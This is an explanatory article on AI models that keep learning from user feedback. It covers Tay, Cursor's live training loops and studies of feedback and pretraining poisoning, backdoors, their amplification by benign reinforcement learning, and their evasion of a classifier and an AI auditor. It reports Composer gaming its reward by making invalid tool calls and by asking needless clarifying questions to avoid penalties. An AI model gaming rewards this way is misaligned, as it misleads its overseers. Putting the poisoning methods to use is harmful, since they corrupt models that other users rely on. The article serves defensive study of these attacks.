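# Continual learning from user feedback: forgetting malicious input while keeping useful updates

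## How deployed models learn from their users

Continual learning from user feedback means continuing to train an AI model after release on what its users do. Feedback can be any user action that the operator turns into a training signal, such as a rating, a correction, an accepted or rejected edit, or a follow-up message. This lets the model improve on real work, but it also gives every user, including hostile ones, some influence over the model. Microsoft ran into this problem early, in March 2016, with an experimental chatbot called Tay.

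Microsoft's research arm and its Bing team released Tay on Twitter as a bot that would learn more about language the more people it talked to (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, fed it offensive messages, and Tay soon began posting its own. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

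The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Tay* describes two ways attackers manipulated the chatbot. They could use its "repeat after me" feature, which let anyone dictate a tweet, or send it tweets, which it seemed to learn from without much filtering. A dictated tweet is a one-time embarrassment, but what the bot learns from one user can affect later conversations with others. It is hard to tell from the public accounts how much of Tay's output came from each.

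Microsoft lost less than a day of learning when it switched off its chatbot Tay. An operator whose model has improved for months on feedback from many thousands of honest users would lose far more by going back to an old copy, because that removes everything the model has learned since, including what honest users taught it. The operator would much rather remove only what the attackers taught, but this is difficult, first because of where a model stores what it learns.

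### Weights, rewards and two kinds of forgetting

A language model is a very large network of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as a change in these weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

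Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs, so it doesn't need example answers. A person or a program gives each output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements.

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, uses feedback from its users to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p −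 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 0.25. Training on this reward therefore produces a model that shows a suggestion only when it is likely enough to be accepted. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but it also depends on what users accept, and users can accept or reject suggestions dishonestly.

A stream is feedback in the order in which it reaches the operator and goes into training. An update is one round of training that changes the deployed model's weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved after an update. Poisoned feedback is feedback that someone gives to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants. All other feedback is ordinary, even if it is mistaken or eccentric.

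Catastrophic forgetting is the unwanted loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data, as distinct from the deliberate forgetting of malicious input. It happens because the new data alter the same weights that hold old knowledge. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models, according to Transformer. A common defence is rehearsal, which mixes stored old examples into the new training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, stresses that the loss can extend to safety, because a model's learned refusal of harmful requests is held in those same weights, with nothing to isolate it.

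In selective forgetting, an operator deliberately makes the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain feedback, while keeping what it learned from the rest. Anyone repairing an attacked model wants to do this without causing catastrophic forgetting. Rehearsal can help, but the old examples it stores may still include poisoned ones, and training on them again could reintroduce the poison.

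### Shared weights, personal weights and written notes

A deployed system can appear to learn without changing its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by what changes as they gain experience. In the mildest case, only the text of the current conversation changes, and its effect ends with the session. A system may also write to an external store that it reads in later sessions, or change its own parameters, including its weights. They add that a store or a set of weights can belong to one user or serve everybody. This last distinction matters a great deal to an operator facing hostile users.

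Chatbot memory features store notes outside the model. When Claude, Anthropic's assistant, appears to remember a user, it is looking up saved text in a database, and its weights have not changed. The operator can simply find and delete a bad note. If harmful patterns have entered the weights, removing them requires altering the model's parameters, and Oxford Martin researchers write that "we don't know how to do this reliably".

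Personal weights are an intermediate option. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the main model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of it. An operator could keep one adapter for each user. An attacker would then corrupt only their own adapter, which the operator could delete without affecting anyone else. But other users wouldn't benefit from an honest user's corrections either. For one person's feedback to improve the product for everyone, the operator has to train shared weights, which mix the contributions of honest and malicious users.

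### Composer's five-hour loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives an unusually full description of a commercial system that learns from its users. It describes how Cursor trains Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request, on live use. Coding models usually practise in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder, so Cursor decided to train Composer on its interactions with real users.

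A cycle begins with a checkpoint that is already serving users. Software in the editor records how people respond to the model's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these interactions. A data pipeline turns this data into rewards, which the training system uses to update all the model's weights. The update may make the model unexpectedly worse, so Cursor tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and Cursor starts collecting responses to it for the next cycle. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

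Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures probably resemble what the training loop rewards, so their improvement is better evidence that the training works as designed than that programmers got more done.

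The older Tab loop gives a clearer result. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs an hour and a half to two hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

The hurry has a mathematical reason. Tab's training relies on the policy gradient theorem, which in its usual form reads:

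∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation (the state of the user's code), a for the model's output, π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the model gives that output in that situation, R for the reward and J for the average reward. To improve the model, developers find the change in the weights that would make each output more probable, multiply it by that output's reward, and average the results. The outputs have to come from the current version of the model, and such data is called on-policy. After a single update, the old outputs are samples from a previous version, so developers can get new on-policy data only by releasing the new weights and seeing what users do.

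Composer's loop is short for the same reason. Its reward signal is noisy even with on-policy data, and training needs large batches. Stale data would make training harder still and raise the risk of pushing some behaviour past the point where more of it helps. But a five-hour cycle weakens security because it leaves little time to examine feedback before it is used to update the weights. If an attacker manages to change one version, that change also affects which outputs users judge in the next round.

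Composer's training loop has gone wrong even without an attacker. At first, Cursor discarded examples where Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward, and Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate would have dropped steeply, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

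In the Composer post, Jackson and colleagues draw an optimistic lesson from these episodes. They argue that a model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done notice and object, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report. This is persuasive as long as users want working code. This feedback offers no protection against people who reward the wrong output on purpose, and the post does not discuss such users.

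### The same loop for personal agents

Composer pools responses from all its customers, whereas in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) a personal agent trains on its own conversations. Each time the user replies, a separate judging model reads the reply and votes several times on whether the agent's previous step was good, bad or neutral. The majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply includes a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judging model condenses it into a hint and adds it to the original prompt. The agent's own model, given the prompt with the hint, then serves as a teacher, and training moves the model without the hint towards the teacher's choices word by word.

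In tests, the agent adapted to a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. Because the users were simulated, the figure is some evidence of speed but not of how well the system would resist a malicious user. The result does show how much influence a few sentences can have when the system converts them into detailed instructions. One server can also handle several people's conversations at once, and if they share a set of weights, what the system learns from one person also affects the others.

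*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) offers continual learning as a service. A developer connects an existing agent to the CLaaS server, which looks like any other chat interface. The system stores the agent's interactions in a buffer, trains a LoRA adapter on random samples from it, and loads the new adapter while the agent is running. In the paper's test, a second model wrote hostile messages meant to make the agent break its instructions. The agent withstood 27.2% of these attacks before any learning, 24.1% with examples from earlier attacks in its context, and 75.2% with the best weight-training method.

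That is a strong result for learning in the weights, though it comes from a small model and 100 scenarios. The attacker also controlled only the messages, while an automatic checker assigned the rewards. An attacker who gives feedback controls part of the reward as well. Under the best method, an interaction can stay in the buffer for up to 50 updates. Deleting it prevents further use but does not reverse the changes it has already made to the weights.

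### What learns from live use in December 2026

The big general assistants follow a different pattern. According to a January 2026 Oxford Martin publication, a developer trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and deploys it. The developer may collect feedback throughout, but uses it to train a new version, which is evaluated before anyone outside sees it. Telling ChatGPT or Claude that it did a good job does not change its weights during the conversation. Evaluators can therefore test a fixed model, and their findings hold until the next release. Feedback can still cause harm, as OpenAI's withdrawal of an over-agreeable ChatGPT update in 2025 showed.

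Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing later in 2026, still class the modification of weights after deployment as "under research", while memory features are in wide use. Cursor's loop is hard to classify. It updates shared weights from live use several times a day in a commercial product, yet each checkpoint passes a round of tests before release and is frozen while it serves users. It is perhaps best described as the frozen pattern with a cycle of five hours rather than the months other developers take, which is fast enough to give it most of the properties of continual learning.

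Cursor's Tab and Composer are the products known to have updated their weights from live use, while ChatGPT and Claude stay frozen between releases. Both claims need some caution. Oxford Martin researchers concede that there is little transparency about how often the large developers update their models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits the new version to more training, harder simulated tasks and a method of giving hints in text, and does not mention the five-hour live loop. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, as Cursor (2026) announced, and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026). The loop is well documented for the spring of 2026, but it is uncertain whether it still runs under the new owner.

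### An invented example

In a hypothetical deployment, an assistant uses one set of weights for all its users. The operator trains it once a day on that day's 10,000 ratings and saves a checkpoint after each update. For the first 30 days, all the feedback is ordinary. From day 31 to day 60, an attacker's 200 accounts each submit one poisoned rating a day. These make up 2% of each day's ratings and total 6,000 by day 60, when the accounts stop. The operator notices the bad behaviour at the end of day 90, after 90 updates and 900,000 ratings, about 0.67% of them poisoned.

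A delay of that length is plausible if the attacker planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Operators measure such behaviour by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. The assistant will also have changed for innocent reasons over the same three months. Users' requests and preferences change over time without any attack, which is called drift, so a good assistant should behave differently on day 90 than on day 30.

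The checkpoint from day 30 is the last one free of the attacker's influence. Rollback puts it back into service and discards all 60 later updates, which contain 594,000 ordinary ratings as well as the 6,000 poisoned ones. In a rerun, the operator restores the same checkpoint and repeats the later updates without the removed feedback, so the first 30 use 9,800 ratings each and the other 30 use the full 10,000. Approximate unlearning starts from the day 90 weights and adjusts them to reduce the influence of the unwanted data without a full rerun. Both a rerun and approximate unlearning require the operator to specify a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose influence should be kept. Ideally, the forget set would be exactly the 6,000 poisoned ratings and the retain set would be the other 894,000.

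On day 90 the operator has no such list. It has 900,000 ratings and 90 checkpoints, but no way yet to identify the 200 accounts. From day 32, honest users were also rating answers from a model that the attack had already begun to change.

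## What a malicious user can change through feedback

The attacker in the invented example gives ratings through 200 accounts but can't see the model's weights and never writes a training example. How much harm they can do depends on their aim and on what the operator accepts from users.

Some attackers want to plant a claim or a habit, such as false news about a company or a preference for insecure code, that then appears in the model's responses to all users. Others want to add a backdoor, and others want to make the model perform worse or lose skills.

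Attackers also differ in their access. The least powerful can only write prompts and rate the answers, and a rating only makes an answer that the model has already written more or less likely. A more powerful attacker controls text that the model trains on, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer later collects or by getting examples into a fine-tuning set. If the operator of an ordinary product trains on users' written corrections, every user has some of this control, because the model can learn to give a correction as its answer.

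### Planting a claim with ratings alone

Ratings look fairly safe by comparison, since the model writes every answer and the user can only approve or reject it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that this gives less protection than it seems to. Their main experiments use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that trains a model on single ratings, with no need for comparisons between answers. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

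L_KTO(θ) = E[ 1 − σ( f · β · [ r_θ(x, y) − z₀(x) ] ) ]

r_θ(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, so r_θ measures how much more likely training has made the answer. z₀ is the average of r_θ over the model's own answers to the same prompt. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how sharply the loss responds. For an upvoted answer, the loss falls as r_θ rises relative to z₀, and a downvote does the opposite. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or who rated it.

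The attacker can upvote a false answer only if the model sometimes produces it. In the study, the attacker writes prompts that make the false answer and the normal one about equally likely, and then rewards the false one. A simple case with two possible answers shows why even odds suit the attacker best. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, the attacker can upvote it in a share p of attempts. Each upvote shifts the model's leaning in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already nearly certain has little room to become more likely. The average effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. The attacker's prompts also have to resemble the questions that other users will ask later, or the change won't carry over to those questions.

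For the main test, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. They poisoned 200 of these (10%) with a false claim about an animal that doesn't exist, and used a public preference data set to stand in for ordinary users. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% when the attacker's prompts had also contained the question that later users would ask. The rate reached 97% when the attacker could edit the data directly and pair the plain question with the false answer, rather than influence training only through ratings.

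The poisoning barely changed the model's general ability. Its scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a widely used exam for language models, stayed at around 60%, so an operator who checked only such scores would have released the poisoned model. The same method raised how often the model chose false financial news from 34% to 80.7%, and how often it chose insecure code to 53%. The 34% starting rate is high because small models readily guess about financial news.

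### Where the attack falls short

Multiple-choice questions make this attack look more effective than it would be in practice, because real users rarely offer the false answer as an option. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the false claims did not appear after training on data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10% to 40% poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the claims appeared in 16% of answers. The attacker with direct data access, however, got the fictional claims into 93% of open answers. Preference training can evidently make a model state a falsehood that the question doesn't supply, but a user who can only rate answers struggles to make the falsehood appear in response to a plain question rather than the contrived prompt in which they rewarded it.

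Insecure code, by contrast, appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after training on the standard 2,000 examples. The researchers suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already do than to make it state a new fact that conflicts with what it learned earlier. If they are right, an operator should worry more about harmful behaviour the model is already capable of than about made-up facts such as invented animals. Insecure code is also harder for an ordinary user to notice, since the program still runs.

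The choice of training method also matters. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the one they prefer. Under DPO, the attack produced poisoned choices in only about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the similarity, since 11% is far below KTO's 65%. The result does suggest that the weakness isn't specific to one training method.

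The experiments trained only small models and used simulated logs of user interactions. The step that draws out the false answer also worked on GPT-5, which gave that answer in 43% of trials, but GPT-5 was not trained on the resulting ratings. The experiments also did not test a loop of daily updates, which might help the attacker. Once one update had made the false answer slightly more common, the attacker could draw it out the next day with a more natural prompt, and so reward it in a setting closer to the one where other users will ask. This is a guess, but it would address the weakness that the open questions exposed.

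### Does the number or the share matter?

In the invented example, 2% of each day's ratings are poisoned. That low share should reassure the operator only if an attack needs to poison a certain share of the data, rather than a certain number of examples.

Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples in their test with false financial news, and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned examples. The success rate was still 73% when the poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, a ratio they give as 1 to 100. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback doesn't counteract them because it concerns other matters.

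The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a roughly constant number of documents comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with the largest seeing over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

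A second experiment by Souly and colleagues is closer to learning from feedback. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of harmless instructions in the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. However, the number of examples showing a refusal always equalled the number of poisoned ones. The experiment therefore shows that adding a lot of unrelated data doesn't remove a backdoor, but it doesn't test whether adding a lot of relevant data, such as additional refusals, would.

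Theoretical work on preference data points towards the share. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse an attacker who reverses some of the preference labels in an existing data set. They study DPO with a simplified, log-linear model, in which the score of each answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. In this setting, reversing one label shifts the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights) by a fixed vector, whatever the weights currently are. The attacker has to find labels whose shifts add up to cancel the pull of the honest data. This gives a minimum cost:

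number of reversed labels ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

The vector g is the gradient of the honest data's loss at the weights the attacker wants, and ‖g‖ is its length. The more strongly honest comparisons disagree with the attacker's goal, the longer g is and the more labels the attacker must reverse. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and others in which the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original data set.

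These findings are consistent with each other if an attack's success depends on how much ordinary feedback concerns the attacker's subject. No honest user rates answers about an imaginary animal or uses a secret trigger, so no honest feedback counteracts the poisoned examples, and a fixed number of them is enough. If thousands of people ask about a subject every day, their ratings would counteract a false claim about it in proportion to their number. The operator would then need to know the share of poisoned ratings among those on the same subject, rather than the 2% in the invented example. For an obscure subject, that share could be close to 100%.

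### How much poison a behaviour needs

The figure of 250 documents is also for a very simple behaviour. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of tasks and answers), reports that just 10 poisoned examples were enough to plant biases in a single type of task. Longer answers were harder to poison, probably because the planted content made up a smaller part of each one. In one test, the 10 examples contained seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 different years on average, and 82% of the items they produced had never appeared in the poison. An operator who searches the feedback for the exact words of a bad answer may therefore find nothing.

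More complicated behaviour needs far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They poisoned the pretraining text and kept all later stages of training clean. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, their four-billion-parameter model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in the agent's input. When they cut the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough to make models produce gibberish, the rate fell to 1.4% in a single run.

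Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests, so an operator can't assume that a bigger model will resist an attack that works on a small one. With the same 0.1% of poison, the attack's success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at four billion.

Under some conditions, ordinary data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that all contained one user name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after training on these lists alone. Adding 100,000 similar lists, which the model wrote without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none, made the copy answer in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the chosen name, but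 never when it contained another name. Replacing the added lists with general instruction data brought the rate back to zero.

The explanation they propose is that poisoned examples on their own are ambiguous. The kind of task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attribute the odd behaviour to either, and it tends to settle on the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule the task out. In a simple statistical model of this, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is:

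L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76. If q is 0, clean data has no effect. Even with unlimited matching data, L can't rise above 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the German experiment.

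Honest feedback on the attacker's subject would thus tend to weaken a false claim that the attacker wants everyone to see, but it could strengthen a backdoor by teaching the model to show the behaviour only when the trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues worked with fine-tuning text and small models, so the effect on ratings is unknown. They also cite an earlier result on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not produce a backdoor that worked on all kinds of request. The attacker in the invented example, with 2%, would be below that level.

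Their 6,000 ratings are still a lot by the standards of most of these experiments. The accounts give 200 on the first day alone, as many as Hillel and colleagues used in the main test. Such an attacker could probably plant a narrow habit, and perhaps a backdoor with a simple effect. Planting a false fact that the model states to everyone without being asked looks harder, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that ratings alone could teach it a complicated sequence of actions.

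### After the attacker stops

From day 61, all the feedback in the example is ordinary, and the planted behaviour may fade. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch languages, then continued pretraining the model on clean text, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

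The effect of poisoned examples may also grow during later training on clean data. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on a dataset that included some poisoned examples, in which the assistant passes the user's question to an outside server before answering. The attacker runs this server and makes it return correct answers. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server in 0% to 0.2% of cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with clean questions and an untampered reward for correct answers, then raised the rate to 40% to 98% on training inputs and 13% to 30% on questions from other sources.

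This growth came from the normal operation of the training algorithm, which generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On the rare occasions when the model contacted the server, it was more likely to be right, so the algorithm reinforced those answers. In the main run with Qwen3-8B, the rate of contact stayed at zero for 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300. In another run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% as the model learned to rely on the server, so a developer watching only the score would have thought training was going well.

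When Lai and colleagues repeated the training on a model with a weaker seed, made with a poison rate of 2%, the behaviour did not grow. They also tried to use the server's replies to plant a preference for one brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B's mentions of the brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%, even though contacting the server was no longer necessary. The attempt failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, which refused to copy the advertising. But it did learn to send users' questions to the server, which looks more like normal tool use than copying an advertisement does.

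That resemblance also defeated the automatic checks. Llama Guard, a program that classifies harmful text, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses from Claude Haiku 4.5's training, and none of the 13 involved the server. The researchers then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times, but only one of its 22 flags was correct. The sample was small and the auditor was general-purpose. The researchers think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch the behaviour.

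None of this poison entered through live ratings. The attacker needed control of some fine-tuning text and of a server that the model could reach during training, and a user who only rates responses has neither. The mechanism still matters for an assistant that keeps learning, because later updates could strengthen a planted behaviour in the same way. In the last 30 days of the example, a planted behaviour that annoys honest users should weaken as they vote it down, but their votes could strengthen one that pleases them, such as writing code that looks simpler because it omits a security check. The operator would then see honest accounts rewarding the attacker's behaviour and would find it difficult to distinguish this from drift.

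### Damaging the model and its memory

For an attacker who just wants to make a model worse, the share of poisoned data seems to matter more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the quality of a language model declines as the share of corrupted text in its pretraining rises. They used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The relative increase Δ followed a power law:

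Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. If small amounts of poison shifted a fully trained model smoothly, a would normally be 2, and halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured value of a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so an operator can't work out a safe poisoned share from measurements of someone else's model. General damage is a poor aim for someone who supplies 2% of the ratings, because it depends on outweighing everyone else and shows up in ordinary tests.

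An attacker can do more by exploiting catastrophic forgetting. *BrainWash* (Abbasi and others, 2024) makes small changes to the data for a model's current task so that learning the task erases what the model knew about earlier ones. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) reports that BrainWash is especially harmful to a defence that protects the weights most important to old tasks.

*Amnesia* describes an attack on rehearsal by an insider who controls only which stored examples the system rehearses, and can't alter the examples, their labels or the weights. The attacker picks more examples from the classes whose rehearsal most harms overall performance, and fewer from the rest. To escape notice, they keep the total number of rehearsed examples fixed and limit how far the mix of classes departs from normal. Sharshar and colleagues found that the attack consistently lowered final accuracy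 and increased forgetting across several rehearsal methods, and that a version with a subtler shift in the mix largely escaped their audits.

Those experiments used image classifiers, and an ordinary user of an assistant has no control over the rehearsal system. But if the operator chose rehearsal examples by their ratings, which would be a natural way to keep good ones, users could influence which skills the assistant rehearses as well as which new answers it learns. For example, 200 accounts that downvoted good answers on one subject might get that subject dropped from rehearsal.

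## Why poisoned and ordinary feedback are hard to tell apart over time

At the end of day 90, the operator in the invented example knows that the assistant behaves badly, but not which of the 900,000 ratings caused this. The poisoned ratings came through the normal buttons, as they did in the attack by Hillel and colleagues, so none of them is malformed. The operator has to look for a pattern across days, but ordinary use produces similar ones. Users' tastes shift without any attack, a bias too small to notice in one day can add up over a month, damage can appear long after its cause, and honest users sometimes reward the same behaviour as an attacker.

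### Drift sets off the same alarms

Systems that learn from data streams often use a drift detector, a program that signals when the model needs to adapt to change. Some detectors track the model's errors, and others compare recent data with older data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that detectors measure how much has changed without examining what the new data contain. In a quiet period, an attacker can send consistent false data and make the system adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, the attacker can send data that contradicts it and slow the adaptation down. A system that treated all unfamiliar data as an attack would avoid adapting to the false change, but it would also stop learning from its users.

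Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, counted a detector's alarms while they poisoned several small classifiers of network traffic. For one classifier, the detector raised 13 alarms on clean data and 13 again when 40% of the labels were wrong. For another, it raised none on clean data and 15 with 40% wrong labels. When they added random noise to the second classifier's inputs instead, the detector raised 24 alarms with 40% of the data affected and none with all of it affected. It probably raised none in the last case because it responds to change, and a stream with the same noise throughout doesn't change. These poisoning rates are far higher than the 2% in the invented example, where any signal would be fainter.

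### What no penalty can fix

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that better tuning can't always solve this problem. They study models that learn from one batch of data after another, such as each day's ratings, with this update:

w_t = the w that minimises { (1/n_t) Σ ℓ(w, z) + ½ ‖w − w_{t−1}‖²_{H_t} }

Here w_t is the weights after update t. The first term is the average error ℓ on the n_t examples z in the new batch. The second term penalises moving away from the previous weights, and the matrix H_t sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. Without this penalty the model fits only the newest data, though an infinite penalty would stop it from learning anything. Adding such a penalty, known as regularisation, is a common defence against catastrophic forgetting.

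Hu and Duan classify attacks by their frequency, their size and whether they shift the pattern of the data. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned updates grows in proportion to T, the total number of updates, and infrequent if the number of poisoned updates stays below a fixed limit. It is unbounded if the permitted size of each poisoning grows at least as fast as T. It shifts the pattern if it pushes the data in some direction on average, rather than only adding scatter that averages out to zero. In the table of their results, convergence means that the model's error shrinks to zero as the updates continue.

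| Frequency | Size | Shifts the pattern? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No method of this kind can guarantee convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No method of this kind can guarantee convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence, if the system compares consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Fast convergence with a specially chosen penalty, proved for a special case |

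Users who keep rating in one direction are closest to the first row. The proof for that row needs only a model with a single weight. The correct value is w\*, and each day's data show w\* plus some random noise. The attacker adds the same amount Δ every day. The update then becomes a weighted average of the old weight and the new data, with a share c_t for the old weight that depends on the penalty. After T updates, the expected error is:

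E[w_T − w\*] = Δ + (c₁ · c₂ · … · c_T)(w₀ − w\* − Δ)

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the model loses its starting error, but a lasting attack that adds Δ leaves it wrong by exactly Δ. Otherwise, the model permanently keeps part of its starting error, even when nobody attacks. No choice of penalty avoids both outcomes. The data are the same whether the correct value is w\* and an attacker adds Δ, or the correct value is w\* + Δ and everyone is honest, so a lasting attack that shifts the pattern is indistinguishable from users changing their minds.

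This worst-case theorem shows that there are learning problems on which every method with this update rule fails. It doesn't show that every attack succeeds, and it doesn't cover methods that store old examples or use information about who sent the data. The attacker in the proof also alters all the data in every update. An attacker who adds Δ to only 2% of a day's data moves the average by 0.02Δ.

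### Comparing two updates

Rare attacks are easier to handle than frequent ones. Honest batches tend to pull the weights towards similar values, so an unusually large step from one day to the next is suspicious. But the step may come from either a malicious batch or an honest one that is undoing the effects of earlier attacks. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma.

Suppose a model has one weight, the correct value is 10, and each day's update moves the weight halfway to the value estimated from that day's feedback. If an old attack has left the weight at 30, two days of honest feedback will move it to 20 and then to 15. If the weight is already at 10, a day of honest feedback will leave it there, and a malicious batch with an estimate of 0 will then move it to 5. The last step is −5 in both cases. The operator can tell them apart by doubling the last step and subtracting the one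 before it, which gives 2(−5) − (−10) = 0 for the honest correction and 2(−5) − 0 = −10 for the attack. The old weight cancels out, leaving the difference between the two latest estimates.

The general version is a detection score:

d_t = ‖ D¹_t (w_t − w_{t−1}) − D²_t (w_{t−1} − w_{t−2}) ‖

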